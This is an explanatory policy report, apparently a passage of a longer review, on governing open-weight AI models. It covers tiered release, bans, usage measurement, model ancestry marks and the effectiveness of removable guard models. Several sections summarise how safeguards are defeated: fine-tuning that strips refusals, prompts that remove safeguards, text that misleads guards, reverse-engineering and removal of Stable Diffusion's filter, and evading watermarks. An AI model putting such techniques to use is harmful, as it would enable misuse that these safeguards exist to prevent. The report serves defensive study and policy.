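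OpenAI was more careful with its open-weight gpt-oss models. It delayed their release, fine-tuned them for malicious tasks as a test, and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The Centre for Future Generations calls OpenAI's approach sensible on its face but criticises it for relying on a "moving target" and having no external oversight. If a developer only has to match the risk of existing models, one company's careless release lowers the standard that other developers have to meet.

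Under the tiered system, most models could remain fully open. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without receiving its weights. The most dangerous models would stay closed, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to them.

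Tse and colleagues use a similar system of three risk zones. A developer may publish a "green" model, which would pose an acceptable risk even if maliciously modified. A "yellow" model requires staged or restricted release, and a developer should not release a "red" model before reassessing it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more broadly through its own service, and finally as downloadable weights. This gave the testers time to find problems, but it did not restrict what anyone could do with the weights afterwards.

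Vetted downloads preserve more control, but every approved user holds a copy. If 500 laboratories each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. One leak could make the model available to everybody. A sandbox avoids this problem but excludes researchers who need to examine the weights directly.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work of setting thresholds, with specialists in fields such as biology, but acknowledge that this could be difficult. In 2025 the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both found that making a biological weapon with AI still required substantial expertise. But they examined different kinds of AI, and RAND presented the risk as much more urgent. A regulator who followed one report might have set a stricter limit than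 one who followed the other.

### Bans and sovereignty

A threshold has little effect unless someone can stop a model that crosses it. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Whether it could depends largely on what the ban covers. A ban on publishing weights would bind the relatively few companies that can train advanced models. A ban on hosting would bind many more, though most are easy to find. A ban on possession would require searches of private computers, and all of Sokhansanj's objections about privacy and enforcement would apply.

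Tiered release needs only a ban on publishing, which is the easiest measure to enforce, but even that could raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. *Responsibility follows control* sets a high bar for a different reason. It would allow a release to be blocked only on extraordinary evidence, when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The essay still accepts that the strongest argument for restriction is that a release cannot be undone.

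Tridgell and colleagues also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. Many national AI projects begin with someone else's open model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they were built, 23 use an existing open-weight model at least in part. Most countries cannot realistically train a model from scratch instead. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries.

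Under restricted access, many governments would therefore have to ask a foreign company or safety institute for permission. Businesses have a similar concern. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights let companies control their data and avoid depending on one provider, but acknowledges that they carry "real and distinct risks".

One answer is that open weights give less independence than they seem to. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe will only exchange one dependency for another if it adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically. China could also stop supplying new ones. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS, a US think tank on security policy, interprets in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. Webster (2026), in *Will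 China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had already written that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. If China did close its models, a ministry could keep using the ones it had downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind.

Dependence on China is also an argument for producing more open models elsewhere. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will cede the global ecosystem to China. More US models would give other countries a choice of suppliers, but each release would still need to be safe enough to publish.

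Without international agreement, limits on release mostly give defenders more time. If American developers withheld a model with dangerous cyber skills and Chinese developers then published an equivalent, defenders might gain only the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July. Özcan and colleagues therefore want safety institutes to develop common standards across countries. MacCarthy would give China an incentive to cooperate by requiring every model to pass a safety review before entering the US market.

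### Five disputed questions

The case for each approach, including the voluntary one, depends on the answers to five factual questions.

1. How much use can anyone other than the user see? Hosts can monitor only what runs on their computers. If the most harmful use takes place there, controls on hosting could achieve a great deal. If it takes place on private machines, governments would have to rely more on limits before release and on users' own choices.

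2. Do safety modules change outcomes when users can switch them off? Sokhansanj's proposal depends on this, and so does part of the case for making developers supply guard models.

3. Do provenance marks last? A duty to mark content achieves little if the mark disappears when someone fine-tunes the model or edits its output. Community labelling has a similar problem once people copy content without its label.

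4. Can outsiders check logs without exposing users? Auditors need enough detail to find misuse or catch a host that breaks its promises. The same records could reveal a patient's illness or a lawyer's strategy.

5. Does a legal duty reach the person who can switch a tool off? A law can require a developer to include a filter or watermark, but the decision to use it may belong to a host in another country or to someone with a laptop. Both may be outside the law's reach, or too numerous for anyone to supervise.

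## Where open-weight models run and who can see them in use

Nobody has complete data on how people use open-weight models. Researchers count downloads from public repositories, traffic through commercial services, private servers reachable from the internet, and companies that disclose which models they run. Each method leaves gaps, and all of them miss most use on laptops.

### Downloads and derivatives

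Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. They used monthly figures from the site for the early period and took daily snapshots from July 2025. By March 2026 the models had reached 2.04 billion downloads, six times the total a year earlier. Models with fewer than ten billion weights, many of which fit on a laptop, accounted for about 75% of downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted news summary, attributes 83% of downloads to models with under one billion weights, but it seems to count every kind of model on the site, including small ones that only sort or index text.

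Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, and they exaggerate the importance of small models. An automated software test can download a small model a thousand times without adding a user, while a company can download a large model once and serve a million customers. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because developers load small models in automated tests. Their count also leaves out downloads from other repositories, such as ModelScope.

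Another measure is the number of derivatives, or modified versions, that people upload. The analyst firm Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from mid-2026, puts the number based on Alibaba's Qwen models at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models at least two modifications away from the original. Derivative counts show which models people like to build on, but they exclude versions that their makers keep private.

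### Traffic at commercial hosts

OpenRouter passes users' requests to hundreds of models at more than 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records for the 13 months to November 2025. Closed models handled most of the tokens, but the open-weight share grew to about a third by late 2025.

A model's traffic can differ greatly from its downloads. Lambert and Brand also used OpenRouter data, limited to the ten busiest open models each month. Meta's Llama models had dropped out of the OpenRouter figures by August 2025, yet they had the second-highest number of downloads by March 2026. A Xiaomi model with 309 billion weights accounted for 27% of the traffic in January 2026, the month after its release, without a matching rise in downloads.

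Without reading prompts, a host can still record the model used, the time, the number of tokens and the account's billing location, as OpenRouter does. To find out what people were using the models for, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

The main weakness is that the data come from one company. They exclude requests that customers send directly to a developer or cloud provider, and everything run on private machines. People who choose a service for switching between models may also be more willing than most to try open ones, though Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, consider the platform representative.

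### Private servers open to the internet

Some private use is visible by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to the internet, where scanners can find it. *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most came and went, and about 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations.

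The total depends heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted 10,600 instances that the company could identify with high confidence. SentinelLABS counted every host it observed over nearly ten months, so it could have counted a home computer more than once if the computer's internet address changed. Censys also found that over a quarter of the instances did not use Ollama's standard port, so a scan of that port alone would miss them.

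SentinelLABS classified 56% of its hosts as on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the networks differently, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. It could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. The models were mostly small, with 8 to 14 billion weights the most common size, and 72% of the quantised versions used four bits per weight.

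Anyone who finds an exposed server can learn which models it offers and sometimes read its standing instructions. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used standard instructions meant to remove safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because many instructions were not visible. The scans did not record what people asked the models.

An exposed server also makes it harder to identify a user, because a stranger can send it requests without the owner's knowledge. Even a complete log might point to the wrong household. Nearly half of the hosts offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other software, so an intruder could do more than generate text.

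These scans provide little information about ordinary local deployment, because scanning from outside can't detect correctly configured laptops or show how many there are.

### Companies that use open models

In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published an investigation of Chinese models in American business. Their staff had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used but that much of this use was hard to track.

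Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models run on servers in the United States, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how many companies use such models. Airbnb's use of Qwen might also involve only a handful of downloads and no traffic through OpenRouter.

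DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families to a significant extent, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. The count excludes smaller uses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and its customers and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it.

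The investigation is good evidence that large companies use these models in important products, but it doesn't show how common this is. The committees chose three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive". The chairs also want to reduce the use of Chinese AI, so they have a reason to emphasize how widely it is used. According to their report, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository. Lambert and Brand's totals put the share at 56% for the language models they tracked, over a longer period, so the share depends partly on what is counted.

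Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product, including any models. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known what they were using, though the list would not have shown anyone how they used it.

Scientific papers are a clearer record of model use because researchers usually name their models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among papers that used a single, open-weight model family, about half used Qwen. Of the 2026 papers that used several families, 87% included an open-weight one, but many of these only compared models and may not have relied on any of them.

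### How much use is out of sight

The largest open models mostly run in data centres. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for a laptop, so nearly all of its use is probably on hosting services or on servers that companies own or rent. An investigator could identify many of these operators, but there may be no one checking what the model does. A cloud company that only rents out the machines, for example, knows who is paying but may not know which model the customer runs.

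Small models can run in either place, and nobody knows how much of their use is local. A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. The ten leading open-weight developers in the OpenRouter study accounted for about 34 trillion tokens in 13 months. A laptop generating 20 tokens a second for an hour a day would produce about 28 million in the same period, so about 1.2 million such laptops would match that total. Fewer would be needed if the laptops' prompts were also counted, as prompts are in OpenRouter's figures.

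Small models have had roughly 1.5 billion downloads, so a million regular local users would not be surprising. But automated systems make an unknown share of those downloads, so the number of users could be much lower. Local use might be a small fraction of total use or might rival the open-weight traffic of a large commercial service, and the available data do not narrow this range much.

A small share of tokens could account for much of the harm. At 20 tokens a second, one laptop could write 10,000 fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each in under two days, while a company's coding assistant might use as many tokens on a harmless project. Attacks that need the strongest models are more likely to use data-centre hardware, so controls on hosts are more likely to affect the most advanced misuse than everyday fraud or harassment.

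### Models without their original safeguards

Several groups have counted models that people modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The modified models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but a few popular ones raised that average. Each of the ten most downloaded had at least 2.5 million.

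In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the research company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They found 3,471 newly modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 copies for each modified model. Most repackaging makes a model smaller or easier to run on consumer hardware. The number of newly modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when modifying models became easier to automate.

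The two studies used different search methods and definitions, so their similar totals do not confirm each other. In a third study, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so some models reputed to have no safeguards still refuse about a quarter or more of these requests. Garcia and colleagues used an AI model to classify what they found and did not check its classifications against human judgments. They also searched mainly by keyword, which would miss a modified model with an ordinary name and description.

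Of the modified models and their copies, 41% had between three and eight billion weights, small enough to run unseen on many laptops. Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use the models. They classified a quarter of these as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest had both legitimate and harmful uses. New projects increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the jump in newly modified models and coincided with improvements to Ollama's model library, which suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available. The project counts don't show how many people use each project.

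### Tracing a model's ancestry

If a developer discovers a serious flaw in a model, people need to know which other models descend from it. The simplest evidence is the label on the repository page, such as the tag on Hugging Face where an uploader can name the base model. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, describes the other information available for each, including its creation date, task and number of downloads. But uploaders can leave out the base model or name the wrong one. Garcia and colleagues could not determine the origin of 6.3% of the entries in their study.

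Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a modified model stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use these similarities to reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, as well as statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

One kind of test for shared ancestry between two models relies on the order of many units inside a model being arbitrary. Researchers can shuffle these units, along with their connections, without changing the model's behaviour. If the two models have separate origins, their units should match no better in the original order than after a random shuffle. Suppose researchers try 999 shuffles and the original order matches better than all of them. If the models were independent, the chance of this would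 be only 1 in 1,000, so the result is strong evidence of shared ancestry, though it does not show which model came first.

These tests require access to both sets of weights, so they could expose a renamed copy on a public repository but not a model that a company keeps on its own servers and offers only through an app. Casper and colleagues describe another option for honest suppliers, in which a developer creates cryptographic proof that a model went through a particular training process. The proof can keep details of the training private.

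### Marks that identify a model

Before releasing a model, a developer can add a mark that later helps someone with access to a model find out whether it is a copy of that release. A watermark on the model's output instead helps someone find out whether AI wrote a particular text, such as a letter. A model could carry an identifying mark and still produce letters with no detectable sign of AI. The two can overlap, since an output watermark unique to one model would also identify that model.

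Casper and colleagues describe two ways to build an identifying mark into the weights. A developer can train the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to a suspected copy. This can work even when the copy is available only through an app. The developer can instead add a faint pattern of changes across the weights, but checking for it requires the model's files. If 50 approved laboratories each received a version with a different pattern, the developer might be able to tell which one had leaked its copy.

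A stronger pattern is more likely to survive modification, but it may be easier to notice or may affect the model's performance. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that people can evade both marks and ancestry tests with some effort. It compares them to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving any.

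### Finding and removing models that break the rules

Repositories could use these techniques to enforce their rules, but current moderation is limited. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 modified models in their study (16.5%) as violating its content policy. Flagged models carried a notice that they were not suitable for all audiences, but their pages were still online. Hugging Face did not necessarily fail to moderate the other 83.5%, because a model without safeguards does not always break the site's rules.

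Part of the difficulty is the number of models. Casper and colleagues write that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. Testing every upload would be expensive, especially if the tests covered what each model could do after further fine-tuning. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, so a repository could start with those. That would protect many ordinary users, but someone looking for a harmful model might choose an obscure one.

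Removing a model's original page also leaves up any copies others have made. One account in the 10a Labs study had published 936 repackaged models before the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues write that downstream copies persist, but don't report how many.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that acting against the people who repackage models would have more effect than acting against those who modify them. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, while more than a thousand accounts had modified at least one model. But one of those three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them lacked safeguards. Closing it would mostly affect people who wanted ordinary models. About a thousand other accounts also repackaged modified models, and some of them could take over the work.

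A more selective approach would be to compare each upload with models the repository has already removed. The repository could then use an ancestry test or identifying mark to catch a renamed copy without testing its behaviour. AISI thinks the main barrier to adopting such techniques is likely to be building them into distribution platforms.

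## Whether safety modules help when users can switch them off

How much harm a removable safety module prevents depends on how much it catches and how many people leave it on. Researchers have tested the catch rates of many modules, but almost nobody has measured how many people leave them on.

### How a guard model reaches a decision

Suppose the school gives the guard model on its server a short written policy to block graphic descriptions of injury but allow factual accounts of historical violence. A student asks what gas attacks did to soldiers in the First World War. Before the question reaches the main model, software sends it to the guard model together with the policy.

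The guard is itself a language model, so it calculates probabilities for the next token. *DARWIN* (2026), a study of attacks on guard models, describes, for several guards, how software turns the output into a decision. With Google's ShieldGemma, the software compares the probability of "Yes", meaning that the message breaks a rule, with the probability of "No". Meta's Llama Guard writes a label, "safe" or "unsafe", and the software looks for that word.

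If the software has access to the guard's probabilities, the deployer can also set a threshold for blocking messages. If the guard gives "Yes" a probability of 30%, a threshold of 50% lets the student's question through and a threshold of 20% blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones.

In the last step, the program around the guard might refuse the request, show a warning or alert a teacher. It can also run the same check on the model's answer. The guard only supplies a label, and whoever controls the program decides what happens next.

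### Fixed categories and written policies

Most guard models learn a fixed list of harms during training. Others judge a message against whatever policy the deployer supplies. The table covers the best-known families, using details from the safety benchmark *TRACE* (2026), *DARWIN* and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which describes a guard for text, images, video and audio.

| Guard family | Weights | Basis for the decision | Output |
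|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 1 to 12 billion | Fixed categories | Safe or unsafe |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 to 27 billion | Four fixed categories | Probabilities of yes and no |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fixed categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2 to 8 billion | Built-in criteria, such as general harm | Yes or no |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) | 8 billion | Fixed categories, plus any the deployer adds | Safe or unsafe |
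| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 or 120 billion | The deployer's written policy | A classification with reasons |

A fixed list of harm categories is convenient if it matches the deployer's concerns. ShieldGemma's four categories are sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation and none of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language, probably because misinformation is not one of its categories. A newsroom worried about false stories would get little help from ShieldGemma.

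Some fixed-category guards allow limited adjustment. For example, a deployer using Qwen3Guard can decide whether to block messages it classes as "controversial". *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets the deployer choose the categories and the sensitivity for each request. A bank could screen mainly for leaks of customer data, while a fiction-writing site could turn off the filter for political content.

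A guard that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, does not always apply it correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations, each paired with policies of increasing difficulty. On the simplest policies, which had about 16 independent rules, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard identified exactly the broken rules in 39% of cases. When the policies also contained exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 2%. GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model in the test overall, fell from 54% to 35%.

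An exact match is a strict standard, because a typical conversation broke five or six rules and a single mistake counted as failure. A school that only wants to know whether to block a message may not care which rule applies. Still, the guard made many errors on the policies with exceptions. Of all the rules listed as broken by the guard or the answer key, about half appeared on only one of the two lists.

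The guard did much better when Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, together with any exceptions that affected that rule. Its rate of exact matches on the policies with exceptions rose from 2% to 42%. A deployer may therefore get better results from a short policy, or from one split into separate checks. However, splitting a policy with 29 rules means running 29 checks on every conversation.

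Rule-based wrappers are programs that instead control a conversation with explicit instructions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, describes several. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails has its own small programming language, Colang, for specifying how a conversation should proceed and which topics to exclude. A tutoring site could use it to answer every question about medication with a fixed message telling the pupil to ask a parent or doctor. Another tool, Guidance, can restrict a model to a set of approved answers.

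A developer can easily inspect a wrapper by reading its rules. But people can ask about medication in many ways, so the wrapper may still need a language model to recognise the topic. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) ran NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini for this reason when it compared safety filters. The wrapper's reliability then depends partly on the language model.

### What guards catch and what they block by mistake

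Few comparisons of guard models are independent. Most come from teams presenting their own guard, who may choose tests that suit it. Zhang and colleagues made an independent comparison, but they measured how well guards follow complicated policies, which is harder than deciding whether a message is harmful.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It took rules from AI regulations and official guidance in 13 jurisdictions and used language models to write test messages in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Turkish. Some harmful requests were plain, while others looked like routine professional enquiries. The test also included harmful answers close to the boundary of what the rules allow. The table gives results for five of the eleven existing guards in the comparison.

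| Guard | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Harmless plain requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 94% | 72% | 44% | 27% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 59% | 14% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 44% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 30% | 16% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 46% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

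These figures exaggerate the advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each message, while the fixed-category guards had only their own lists. Some of the rules came from regional regulations that those lists may not cover. The gap nearly disappeared on six older multilingual benchmarks. There, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 0.71 and Qwen3Guard 0.69 on F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Nemotron Safety Guard did better than both, at 0.76.

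The smallest Llama Guard is the most worrying case for local deployment. It would fit easily on a laptop, but on this test it flagged harmful and harmless messages at almost the same rate, which is about as good as guessing. Its small size alone doesn't explain this, because a Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion weights caught 48% of the plain harmful requests and flagged 12% of the harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues also built their own guard, which had the highest catch rates in their comparison. They trained it on data from the same project as the test, so this result is weaker evidence than their figures for other guards. The labels are also imperfect, as human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time on a sample of messages.

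Other developers also report many false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compares guards on 72,229 items in six languages. Two Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content, while the developers' own guard flagged 9.8%. These rates matter because most messages are harmless. If a service received 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its guard caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would stop 90 harmful messages and 990 harmless ones.

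The false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary use than in tests, because test designers often choose harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. But even a 1% rate would produce 99 false alarms in this example, more than the number of harmful messages caught. A user who keeps seeing ordinary questions blocked has a good reason to switch the module off.

Guards that work well in English can do worse in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports an F1 of 0.97 for gpt-oss-safeguard in English, but warns that English scores are a "deceptive ceiling" that does not carry over to languages with less training data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its own small guard catches 92.5% of harmful responses across 17 languages, but about a quarter of its flags are wrong, and it performs worse in Hindi and Thai. Someone who adapts an open model for a neglected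 language may therefore have no guard that works as well as it does in English.

### The cost of running a guard

A guard uses memory and adds a delay to every message it checks. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard takes up about ten gigabytes, while HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion weights, would need less than half a gigabyte at the same precision.

Safety checks cause delays of a few hundredths of a second to about a second in published tests. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, a dedicated detector from the company Enkrypt AI took about 0.04 seconds per message, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a judge, took almost one second. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports an average of 0.06 seconds for its own guard, or 0.24 seconds if the guard first has to find the relevant policy.

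On a laptop, a guard's explanations could cause most of the delay. At 20 tokens a second, a guard that gives a one-token verdict adds little delay once it has processed the message, but writing 200 tokens of reasoning first adds ten seconds. A deployer with a fast server may accept the delay for better decisions, but a person chatting with a local model probably won't.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

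The best-known optional filter for an open-weight model came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. The filter checked each finished image and replaced any that seemed explicit with a black one. The developers had not documented how it made that decision, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked it out from the public code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022).

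The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, so that a picture and an accurate description of it have similar lists. The filter compared each new image with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept, and blocked the image if its similarity to any of them exceeded a set threshold. If an image resembled any of three further concepts, all depictions of children, the filter lowered the thresholds.

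The developers published the 17 lists of numbers but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. All concerned nudity or sexual content, so the filter did not block violence or gore. It also missed some sexual images and blocked some innocent ones. When they asked for a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's or with "a man".

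The developers said they had hidden the concepts to spare people from seeing explicit material. The secrecy did little to stop people who wanted to avoid the filter, and it made it harder for people who kept the filter to know what it missed. Someone building a drawing app for children, for example, could not have learned from the documentation that the app needed a separate filter for violence.

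Stability AI began with a controlled release to researchers and made the model public 12 days later. The safety filter was added to the code only three days before the public release. Users could easily remove it, and *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites a tutorial from the same month that was advertised as a way to do so in five seconds.

*DiffGuard* (2024) reports that open models available through Hugging Face's library for image generators still used the filter, and calls it the only open-source option designed for this purpose. People who relied on the library therefore got a filter without having to look for one, but there is no public count of how many left it on.

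### How many people keep modules on

No published study appears to have counted how many deployers or private users of open-weight models keep a safety module running. Companies are not required to disclose which filters they use.

The closest evidence is about documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 75% had some safety-specific information on their pages, but only 21% mentioned an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. A model's popularity had almost no relation to how thoroughly its page covered safety. These figures measure what developers tell users, not whether users install safety filters.

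Counts of modified models don't show how often users switch off safety modules either. They show that many people want models that don't refuse requests, but refusals come from the model's weights, not from a separate safety module. Someone could run a modified model behind a strict guard model, or run an unmodified model with no guard.

In the absence of data, this example uses invented numbers. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to local models that come with a safety module. Of these, 800 come from people who leave the module on, perhaps because they are careless or curious, and 200 come from determined people who disable it. If the module catches 90% of the requests it checks, it stops 720 of the 800 and none of the 200. It therefore stops 72% of all the harmful requests, even though anyone could have switched it off.

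The 90% catch rate is optimistic for some guards. In *BabelSafe*, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of disguised requests and Qwen3Guard caught 4%. The module would stop 576 of the 1,000 at the first rate. It would stop only 32 at the second, so it would hardly matter how many people kept it on.

A stricter module could also stop fewer requests. Suppose a lower threshold raises the catch rate from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms lead 60 of the 800 to switch the module off. It would then check 740 requests and stop 703, down from 720. A developer who wants people to keep an optional filter on should therefore weigh false alarms as heavily as the catch rate.

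Some people may also switch the module off after a refusal. If a third of the 720 blocked requests came from people who did this and tried again, only 480 would remain blocked. A module helps most when a refusal makes people reconsider, or when they hadn't realised their request was harmful.

Users cannot switch off a module that a host or deployer controls, such as a guard on the school's server or one that a company uses in its products. The 200 determined people would have to trick the guard or use another model. Zhao and colleagues added text designed to mislead guards to some of their harmful requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard still caught 43% of those. At that rate, the module would stop 86 of the 200 requests in addition to the 720, if none of the determined users switched to another model.

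The strongest case for releasing guard models with open weights is that other developers can build them into products, so a small company or a school doesn't have to create its own. The UK AI Security Institute values them partly for this reason.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Someone who disables a guard model still faces any safeguards built into the main model. Most of these are refusals that the developer adds late in training, and they are fairly easy to undo. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that when OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss as a test, the model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities.

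Researchers have developed training methods that aim to make safeguards harder to undo, a property called tamper resistance. One common measure is the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. Each step updates the model's weights once, usually based on a small batch of examples. Developers of these methods often report strong resistance, but Casper and colleagues found that it tends to be much weaker in outside tests. To their knowledge, the best protections added after the main phase of training last only several hundred steps in such tests. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

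These methods have trouble because the dangerous knowledge often remains in the weights. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a model learns most of what it knows.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. About 8% of the documents in their main dataset contained at least two terms from a list of specialist terms they had compiled. In one version, they removed all of these documents. In another, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

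O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered text and compared them with one trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the targeted biology, but about as well on general knowledge and reasoning. The difference persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Protections added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

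It is less clear how much protection this gives in practice. Casper, who co-led the experiment, and his colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text could be a greater obstacle, but nobody knows how much it would slow an attacker. The models were small by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about related biology rather than a real attempt to make a weapon.

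OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous biology text and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They found that the two models performed about equally well on biology and concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

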